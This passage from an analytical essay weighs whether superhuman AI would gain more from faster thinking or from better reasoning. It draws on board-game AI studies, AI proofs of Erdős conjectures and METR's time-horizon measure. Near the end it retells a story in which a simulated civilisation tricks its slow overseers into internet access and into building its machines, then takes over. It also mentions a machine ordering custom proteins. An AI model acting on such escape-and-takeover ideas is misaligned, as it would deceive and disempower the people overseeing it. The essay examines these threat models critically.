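These observations are good evidence that culture accounts for a large share of human power, but weaker evidence that human brains are nothing special. Chimpanzees, elephants and killer whales also pass on behaviour, but none has built up knowledge as people have. Henrich himself argues that brains and culture developed together. Cooking, for example, allowed smaller stomachs and larger brains, which could then learn more culture.

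Yudkowsky treats the problem as dividing credit for the human lead over chimpanzees, as one might work out how much of a portfolio's return came from shares and how much from bonds. The more of the lead that comes from a larger population, writing or better brains, the less can come from the other two. One objection is that these factors depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra.

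Culture might also have been a one-time gain, because a species that has learned to accumulate knowledge cannot learn it again. If so, a machine could not repeat the leap. Yudkowsky sets out a debate on this point using a hypothetical population of a hundred million, and a simple model helps to explain it. Suppose each person discovers one unit of knowledge in a lifetime. If nobody passes anything on, the best-informed person has one unit. If people pass on 1 per cent of what they discover, the total is a million units. If they pass on everything, the total is a hundred million, which is only a hundred times more, although the first 1 per cent multiplied knowledge by a million. In this model, a thousand machines that shared everything would accumulate only 1,000 units, a thousandth of what a hundred million people would accumulate by sharing 1 per cent.

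The model favours the sceptic, but it assumes that the machines are few and no better at discovery than people. Yudkowsky offers the printing press as a counter-example. Printing only improved the sharing of knowledge, which speech and writing had already made possible, yet the growth that followed it seems to have been larger than the growth that followed either of them. That counts against the idea that the big gain came from being able to share knowledge at all. Many other things changed in the same centuries, so the example is suggestive at best.

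Culture does not explain differences between people who share one. Von Neumann's brain was less than twice the average size, and he had access to the same libraries as his colleagues, but his scientific output was far more than twice theirs. Yudkowsky also argues from the fact that human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If better thinking had stopped being useful, each improvement in the brain's efficiency should have let it shrink and save energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained useful enough to justify the energy it used. The extra capacity may have gone into learning from others more than into reasoning alone, so brain growth also fits Henrich's account. It is mainly evidence against the idea that better thinking brought sharply diminishing returns as humans evolved.

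Yudkowsky accepts that human ancestors crossed some important thresholds. He finds it hard to believe that such a young species is already 99 per cent of the way over them, and even harder to believe that no more lie ahead. People cannot, for instance, rewrite their own mental procedures or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error.

### Upper bounds on intelligence

One of Hutter's results seems to rule out unlimited intelligence. The measure he developed with Legg scores every agent between zero and one, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the worlds that predicted what it saw. It then works out which plan would earn the most reward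 on average across all these worlds, takes the first step and starts again.

No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them would ever finish. Real machines can only approximate it. Hutter compares this with perfect play in chess and Go. He thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect player of Go, a much larger game.

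The intelligence score has a maximum because it runs from zero to one. That maximum doesn't show how close any mind has come to it, just as an exam's maximum of 100 marks doesn't show how well the candidates did. The choice of scale also affects how fast progress looks. Hutter considers converting a score I into 1/(1 − I), so that scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. The same series of machines appears to level off on the original scale and to grow explosively on the converted one. Hutter found the original scale more natural, since a machine that moves from 0.998 to 0.999 has improved only slightly.

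He also suggested that a tiny difference in score might decide which agent survives or gains power, though he called his comparison with split-second wins in sport "an admittedly weak analogy". A better analogy is a long project that needs 1,000 correct decisions in a row. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time has about one chance in 23,000 of completing it, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time succeeds more than a third of the time. An agent can therefore score close to the maximum and still perform far worse in practice than one that scores slightly higher.

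Hutter was not certain that people are far below the bound. He noted that behaviour people once dismissed as irrational often turns out to be sensible once observers understand its goal, so people may already be better at achieving their goals than they seem. Kelly similarly asks what evidence there is "that the limit is not us". He argues that since temperature, space and speed are finite, intelligence should be finite too.

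A limit on intelligence can be finite and still be far above human ability. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. The mistakes that Yudkowsky lists are some evidence that people are not at the limit, and the constraints on brains are further evidence. A brain has to run on a fraction of the body's energy and fit through the birth canal. The birth canal may not be a hard limit, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, but a machine faces neither constraint. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution, working within these constraints, had produced the best possible mind.

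### One scale or many

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence has no top, because it is not a single quantity. He asks readers to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, by intelligence. No scientific evidence supports any particular order. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly therefore calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He expects machines to have many new kinds of mind, some better than people at particular things, and prefers to call them alien rather than superhuman.

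He is probably right that animals cannot be lined up neatly, and this weakens Hutter's sequence from worms to dogs to humans. But the sequence does not need a complete ranking, because one mind can be better than another at everything that matters for some purpose even if the two cannot be ranked overall. Squirrels remember acorns better than people do, but people control what happens to squirrels because that control does not depend on remembering acorns. Keeping control of resources probably depends on abilities such as planning, persuasion and invention.

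Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will always do each thing worse than a specialist. This is a good rule for designs with equal resources. A modern phone is a worse camera than a professional one, but it takes far better pictures than an early camera did because its parts are much better. Similarly, a general mind with more computing power and memory than a human could beat people at everything they do, while losing to specialised machines at each task. Kelly observes that no single industrial machine outperforms an average person at every physical task. This is a good reason to expect general superiority to be difficult, but it isn't evidence that it is impossible.

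Other critics accept that a machine might be better than people in every respect but argue that its advantage would lie only in its equipment. It would perform the same mental operations as a person, with more speed and memory, and could explain anything it discovered to a patient learner. A crane, similarly, lifts as people do but with more force. This may be true, and it is close to Deutsch's view, but it would not make the advantage any smaller. People without cranes did not build skyscrapers by lifting for longer. Under the extra-time test, an advantage in equipment counts as one of quality if the weaker mind could not catch up in any realistic amount of time.

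### How wide the human range is

If minds can be compared at least roughly, people may occupy only a small part of the range. Yudkowsky argues that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny when measured by neurons or by how much evolution it took, though forecasters picture it as about as wide as the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Better minds would then be possible just a small step beyond the best humans, and a machine that reached the level of an average person might pass Einstein almost at once.

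In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander compared the claim that the range of human ability is tiny with data collected by the researcher Katja Grace. If the claim were true, programs should have crossed that range quickly. But chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs also improved gradually until AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

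Grace attributes differences in people's intelligence to harmful mutations, which keep arising and make some brains work less well than others. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it worse, but adding a random part would not necessarily improve it. Differences between people could therefore be large even if going beyond the best of them were very hard, so the gap between an average person and von Neumann does not prove that minds better than his are possible.

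Alexander also considered whether most people make poor use of their brains. Catching a ball involves solving difficult equations in milliseconds, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compared this to a child with a powerful gaming computer who can only run Minecraft and has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. If the comparison is right, the brain's hardware could support much better deliberate reasoning than people manage, and a machine that used similar hardware directly would have a large advantage. Alexander saw driving as a problem for this idea. It ought to suit the brain's built-in abilities, yet self-driving cars also seemed stuck for years between the worst and best human drivers.

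His other possibility is that the human range really is enormous. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (five units against two). Nobody knows which comparison is appropriate, so the measure cannot settle which gap is larger. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from about 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is between 275 and 500. The largest and smallest human brains thus differed by nearly as much as the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee brain. Brain size is a poor guide to individual ability, though. Yudkowsky puts its correlation with IQ at around 0.3 and warns that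 childhood nutrition and disease could account for some of that.

The best human mind so far is unlikely to be the best that human genes could produce, because nobody carries all the favourable variants that exist in the population. Alexander cites a stronger but less sound claim, a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. Alexander translates this as an IQ of about 1,000. On the usual scale it would be 1,600, but neither number means much, because IQ compares people with each other, and the highest score expected among eight billion people is only a little over six standard deviations above average. The calculation also assumes that the effects of many genes keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever existed.

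If human ability spans a wide range, a machine improving at a steady rate would take longer to get from the level of the least able people to that of the most able. Alexander noticed that a wide range would also be worrying, because it would mean evolution had covered an enormous distance in the few million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. That suggests that once a mind has the right basic design, making it much better may mostly be a matter of adding more of the same.

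## What existing AI systems show about speed and quality

Researchers can give an AI program more time or better-trained judgement and measure how much each helps. Board games are the easiest place to do this because every game has a result, and the part of the program that judges positions is separate from the part that looks ahead.

### Trading search for judgement

AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines a neural network with a search routine. The network, a program with millions of numbers adjusted during training, estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore the most likely continuations. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. The search finds better moves than the network would pick alone, and training adjusts the network until it picks those moves without searching. The next round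 of search then starts from better estimates.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from three to nine cells across, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play each other. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computing needed only about one-fifteenth as much computing during play to perform equally well. If that rate held throughout, a network with about 200 times as much training could play without any search and still match one that examined 512 positions before each move.

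Training happens once, but it reduces the computing needed at every move. Jones was surprised that, of computing during training and computing during play, one could replace the other so easily, because he had expected the same improvement to take much less computing during play. He concluded that search only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve the network's choices in every position that might arise.

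Jones also found no sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had learned some key insight. A program with twice its opponent's computing won about two Hex games in three. The odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing and the highest number wins. Jones said this might be a coincidence. If it isn't, skill at Hex is a stock of strategies that grows steadily with computing, and better judgement is only a larger stock.

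In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million games that people had played online and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. They then trained a network of 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the roughly 15 billion resulting scores. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the highest, without working through any replies. Against people at fast chess it earned a rating of 2895 on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memory cannot explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

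The researchers also ran a tournament among programs. Its ratings are not comparable with human ones.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, position-judging network | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations a move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, position-judging network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, full program | 400 simulations a move | 2858 | 99.6% |
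| Largest network from Ruoss and colleagues | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds for each position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Adding search to AlphaZero's network raises its rating by 478 points, while switching to Leela's better network without adding search raises it by 426. On the usual scale, either gap means that the stronger side is expected to score more than 90 per cent. Making both changes adds 866 points, close to the sum of 904, so in this comparison search and better judgement improved play largely independently and by about the same amount.

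The two Stockfish entries use roughly the same amount of time, since 50 milliseconds for each of about 30 legal moves comes to 1.5 seconds. One version has to spread that time evenly over the moves, while the other can concentrate on the moves that matter. The second version rates 224 points higher because it uses its time better, with no extra speed.

Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between programs trained so differently. Their network is also weaker than its rating against people implies. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, perhaps because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes, or because people resign lost positions where a program would keep playing. The network also learned its judgement from Stockfish's search, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to score the training data. It never became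 as strong as Stockfish, so it shows that learned judgement can replace search during play, but not that such judgement can go beyond what search has found.

It is also unclear to what extent such a network avoids looking ahead. Data passes through its layers in sequence, and smaller test versions played better with more layers, up to about 16. The researchers suggest that the layers may carry out successive steps of the kind of calculation used in search.

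*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a newer Leela network, plays at grandmaster strength from a single pass, without scoring the moves one by one. Its test games are weak evidence for this, since five straight wins against one player rated a little over 2100 show only that BT4 is clearly better than a strong amateur. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) contains a more telling example, in which a search-free network correctly evaluated a fortress, a defensive set-up that the side with more pieces cannot break. Fortresses are hard for search because every line still ends with one side ahead on pieces, however deep the search goes. The position was hand-picked, though, so it doesn't show how often the network gets such cases right.

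The best game-playing programs still use both search and good judgement. Stockfish 17, the strongest chess engine at the time of *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), combines search with a neural network's evaluations. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a trained network with a set of explicit rules for choosing moves in Hex on a 13×13 board. With search, the network beat its search-free version in 81 to 99.6 per cent of games. But the rules beat the network every time, whether neither side used search or both did, so adding search to both sides did not make up for the network's worse judgement.

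Good judgement on average can still hide large gaps, since superhuman Go programs have lost to unusual play that weaker opponents can exploit.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A program with better judgment than people might contain knowledge that people could learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such chess knowledge in AlphaZero. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans, discarded any that also showed up in human games, and kept those that helped another program choose AlphaZero's moves. They then found positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

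Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to solve one set of positions, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and tried a new set that illustrated the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The four scored 0, 33, 25 and 38 per cent before studying the analysis and 42, 58, 42 and 44 per cent afterwards. Judging by the percentages and the test design, they gave about 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after.

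In one of AlphaZero's ideas, a bishop moved to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. This seemingly pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the opponent's king enough to justify giving up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster called the bishop move clever, and improved from solving none of four positions on that theme to solving two of four.

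The experiment supports the view that people can follow some ideas they would not have found, but the evidence is weak. The last grandmaster improved by only one position. The experiment had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and if each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by chance about one time in 16. The players sometimes considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it, so the scores may understate what they learned. The ideas also came from the network and the search together, so some of what the grandmasters learned may have come from calculation.

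### Open problems in mathematics

Chess moves can be checked with a stronger engine, but research mathematics has no equivalent, and most reports of AI successes there leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measured both successes and failures by giving five AI models the same 68 open conjectures. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Adamczewski works, published the results in September 2026.

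The conjectures are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or helped to popularise. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 or 72 hours of working time.

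OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Epoch then ran more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
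| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Conjecture 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Powers of two have this property, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has it, and its largest number is smaller. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra found a construction in which the largest number falls below any such fraction, however small, once n is large enough.

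These results are some evidence of a difference in quality. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, so they seem to be well within its reach, while Sol spent its whole budget on each and failed. Astra's prices were about twice Sol's, so Sol could produce about twice as much reasoning for the same money, but this did not make up the difference. A proper extra-time test would give Sol hundreds or thousands of times as much reasoning, which Epoch did not do.

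The two-to-nothing score is a poor guide to how large the difference is. A model that reasons well but has weak Lean skills might find the right argument, run out of money translating it into Lean, and score zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the prose version could cite.

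A solution also doesn't prove that a model had a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem can be solved by a small variation on known methods that everybody happened to miss, and that experts need a long time to tell such a variation from a new idea. Astra's disproof of conjecture 74 used only elementary methods. On a first reading, its six disproofs of the conjecture contained three distinct arguments. This suggests that Astra wasn't reciting a single argument, but it may also mean that the answer was easy to reach once somebody tried. The test also doesn't measure the ability to choose a good question, which many mathematicians find harder than answering one.

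### The standing of OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI's own announcements are more impressive than Epoch's results but harder to interpret. In May 2026 the company reported that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI said it used a general-purpose model with no special training in mathematics and no added program to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it, so it is among the best-established of these results. It is also an unusually good candidate for a win by judgement rather than speed, but that assessment relies on the company's own description, which doesn't include how many attempts the model needed.

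In August OpenAI announced ten more results, this time from Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI also tried other major problems without success and did not disclose how many. Some of the credit may belong to whoever chose the problems. Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reported that Sol and Fable had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Those models may have benefited from people already knowing that the problem was solvable and worth the effort, but part of Astra's apparent lead seems to have come from being the first model anyone tried on it.

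On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a newer, unnamed model. They cover 372 groups of results, which the company judged the most significant from roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

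Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the papers were published without full verification.

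Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate for one day's checking, but it is too early to treat the rest as correct because mathematicians need months or years to review a major proof. The manuscripts with Lean proofs are much more likely to be correct, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI published its August results. Caution about the company's claims is reasonable, since in October 2025 one of its executives wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems.

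### Winning by speed and numbers

Some impressive results owe much more to quantity than to quality. In July 2026 the programmer Sumner reported that about 50 AI workflows running in parallel had taken 11 days to port 535,496 lines of code, which means rewriting it to work in a different setting. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day in total, but each workflow averaged fewer than 1,000 a day, or about 40 an hour if it ran nonstop. The result is remarkable mainly because there were 50 workflows running at once that could work around the clock. Porting code is also easy to divide up, and there is an existing program to copy. A large enough team of programmers could have done it, so under the extra-time test the advantage is speed.

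A similar case in mathematics is AlphaEvolve, an AI system that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert in the relevant area might have found any one of these results in a few months of work. At three months each, the 23 improvements alone would have taken one person nearly six years.

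OpenAI's most famous result is harder to classify as a matter of speed or quality. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the AI's proof shows that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. About 10,000 AI agents, or copies of the model working on their own parts of the task, took 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of continuous work. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. At three-quarters of a word per token, reading all of it would take a person about 80 full-time working lives.

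The quality of the model may have mattered as well as the collective advantage of running many copies, because 10,000 copies of a much weaker model might have produced only 130 billion useless tokens. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a weaker model. The solution was also not far beyond human ability, since mathematicians had expected this to be the next of the seven problems to be solved. Two researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had just proved a related result for fluids without friction, after about a year of work that sped up sharply when they used AI models.

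By late September mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Gómez-Serrano called it "not written for humans" but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The mathematician Terence Tao worried that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries. Following an idea may therefore be easier than finding it only if somebody first explains it well. The grandmasters had such an explanation in AlphaZero's analysis, one position at a time.

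### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

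Two models that succeed equally often on four-hour tasks have the same time horizon, even if one finishes the tasks in ten minutes and the other takes two days. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't imply that a model works for four hours, or that it works quickly. Making a model ten times faster changes its horizon only if the extra speed lets it finish within a time limit or try more approaches.

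The horizon is closer to a measure of quality, but it combines different kinds of quality. A task may take a person a week because each step is difficult or because it has a thousand easy steps. In the second case, success depends mainly on avoiding a fatal mistake. If a model has a constant 1 per cent chance of failure for each hour of human work in a task, its chance of success falls to one half at about 69 hours. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon to about 138 hours, although the model may be no better at any problem that requires an original idea. Greater reliability is a real and useful improvement in quality, but it is different from being able to make a discovery like relativity.

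The measure also stops working at the point where superintelligence would begin, because METR needs people who can do a task in order to time them. Mathematicians had failed to settle conjecture 1 for 95 years, so nobody knows how many human hours it represents. Astra's successful attempts took 27 and 84 hours, but those are the machine's working times, and we can't infer its horizon from them.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

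Hutter expected the benefit of longer thinking to level off for agents with a fixed method, and Jones found this in Hex when he let individual networks examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move. Their strength rose steeply at first and then flattened. More training kept improving the networks until they approached perfect play on a nine-cell board, which no method can surpass.

Epoch's repeated attempts show something similar in a harder setting. Spending about eleven times as much as the original run raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five, but most of the money went on conjectures that Astra never solved. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of these, between two and five each, and all of them failed. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be about 3 per cent, so Astra's average chance per attempt on those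 problems was probably below 2 per cent.

More time and more attempts help with different problems. A fresh start helps a reasoner that sometimes picks a bad approach and sticks to it, which may explain why conjecture 74 cost Astra $47 one time and $271 another. Extra time helps a reasoner that has the right approach but still has to work out the details. Neither helps much if it almost never produces the necessary idea. Adamczewski and Bloom left to future work a systematic measurement of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

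A different model may do better where more effort fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, and attributes many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release. Astra had failed repeatedly on 56 of the 68, so at least five of the 17 solved conjectures must be among those 56. OpenAI said an average result in that release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That figure may not be typical of these conjectures, and the company chose which results to publish. But if the figure is roughly right, the newer model did not solve them by thinking for enormously longer.

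## How better reasoning could outpace humans

Suppose a researcher has 1,024 possible explanations for a disease, exactly one of which is right, and can run one experiment a week. If each experiment eliminates half of the remaining explanations, 512 are left after the first week, 256 after the second and one after the tenth. If each experiment eliminates only a tenth, the search takes about 66 weeks. A mind that thinks a million times faster but designs equally poor experiments still needs about 66 weeks, and spends nearly all of them waiting for results.

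A researcher can expect an experiment with a yes-or-no result to halve the list at best. Experiments with four equally likely results could cut the list to a quarter each time and finish the search in five weeks. A better reasoner can therefore save time by finding experiments that split the possibilities more evenly or have more possible results.

The figure of 66 weeks is harsh on the poor experimenter, because it assumes that a poor experiment never removes more than a tenth of the list. If each experiment tests whether the answer lies in one particular tenth, the answer will occasionally be there, which eliminates the other nine-tenths. Allowing for this, the poor experimenter needs about 21 weeks on average, roughly twice as long as the good one. But the example also generously assumes that the right explanation is already on the list, and a researcher who never thinks of it will never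 finish.

A weaker experimenter has ways to catch up. A fast mind could spend its idle days improving its designs, turning its speed into better experiments. A weaker experimenter could also pay for more laboratories. Seven laboratories that each ran a different poor experiment could together eliminate slightly more than half of the remaining explanations every week and finish in ten weeks. But a good designer with ten laboratories might finish in one week by giving each explanation a ten-digit binary number and having each laboratory test a different digit.

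### Waiting for the world

Yudkowsky treats time, which he defines as the ability for events to happen one after another, as an economic resource. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. He notes that Intel could afford to hire many more researchers but doesn't. He infers from this that the company expects its largest returns from discoveries that have to follow its current ones.

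Computers can carry out very long sequences of steps. If people had talked without pause for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. An ordinary 2013 processor could carry out about 10^14 steps in a day, each depending on the one before, though each step is far simpler than a remark. A machine that used this ability for thinking would have an enormous lead in any field where progress depends only on long chains of thought.

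Yudkowsky's example of such a field is pure mathematics. Astronomy is close to the opposite, and he thought that doubling the speed of every astronomer would do little because they would still be short of telescope time. To place other fields, he asked whether their laboratories close at night. Physicists schedule every minute on a particle accelerator, but most laboratories shut so that people can sleep, so he concluded that instruments do not limit most research. But a laboratory can close at night and still be limited by something other than thinking. A biologist may go home because the cells need until morning to grow, and a laboratory with plenty of ideas may have too few people to move samples around.

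Faster thinking helps less when more of a project is spent waiting. Suppose a project takes twelve rounds, each with three days of thinking and one day of waiting for results, or 48 days in all. A mind that thought almost instantly would finish in 12 days. So would a mind that thought at ordinary speed but reasoned well enough to need only three rounds. If each round instead took one day of thinking and three of waiting, the faster mind would need 36 days and the better reasoner would still need 12.

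A fast mind might also speed up the physical work it depends on. Yudkowsky points out that people have had little reason to build very fast laboratory robots while slow human thinking limited the pace of research, and that a machine limited by its robots would invest in better ones. But building equipment takes longer than rewriting a program. He compares this delay with the first nuclear reactor, in which about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, so the reaction took two minutes to double. If it had been able to sustain itself without those neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a small part of the work that has to wait for physical processes could limit the speed of all of it.

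He also suggested that a machine could avoid the delay if it could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone. It could then order custom proteins from existing laboratories and use them to build molecular factories "very soon thereafter". DeepMind's AlphaFold program has since predicted the structures of most known proteins, and molecular factories have not followed. AlphaFold also learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so it didn't succeed by thought alone. The example doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since designing a working machine is harder than predicting a shape, but it shows how easily a forecaster can overlook a step that turns out to take most of the effort.

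Yudkowsky thinks a fast machine would be like a civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, looking for the quickest way to get faster tools. The wait might be long for the machine but short for everybody else. He jokes about a machine that takes over the world in four days after waiting twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins. But he doubts that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in machine growth, and expects better algorithms to matter more.

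### Getting more from the same evidence

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about a mind that can learn a great deal from very little. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second. The changes stop after a month and a half, leaving about four million bits of data. People work out that the data form a picture, probably of objects in a space with five dimensions. Ten years later a second picture arrives. It fits that theory and counts against the main rival, and physicists begin working out how the objects move. By the fifth picture they can predict nearly everything they see.

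The people conclude that they live in a computer simulation run by beings who are slower and not very bright. They study the beings' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The takeover lasts three days in the beings' time, which is half a billion years for the people.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently. The limit of one halving of the possibilities per bit of data still holds, but it is so far above human performance that it offers little reassurance. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

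A superintelligence that saw three webcam frames of a falling apple might put general relativity on its list of hypotheses, but it would need other evidence to choose it over the alternatives. Einstein's predictions for the apple differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Thinking of the theory that early would still be an advantage, since human physicists took more than two centuries after Newton to do so. But the story is weak evidence for better reasoning as opposed to faster thinking, because its people have the work of an entire planet and ten years for each picture. Its last line credits them with being smarter and thinking faster, but much of their advantage comes from having half a billion years to think.

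Some systems also limit what any mind can predict. In a chaotic system like the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 20 days. Better reasoning could extract more from the measurements but could not supply the missing precision. Better reasoning might still help, because people can often steer a system they cannot predict. A sailor, for example, can stay on course by correcting after each wave, without knowing where every wave will be tomorrow.

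In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend this objection to human affairs. They think some outcomes depend so much on chance that trained people already predict them almost as well as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting claim depends mainly on how much of the error is unavoidable, which is hard to measure without a better forecaster to compare people with.

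### Persuasion

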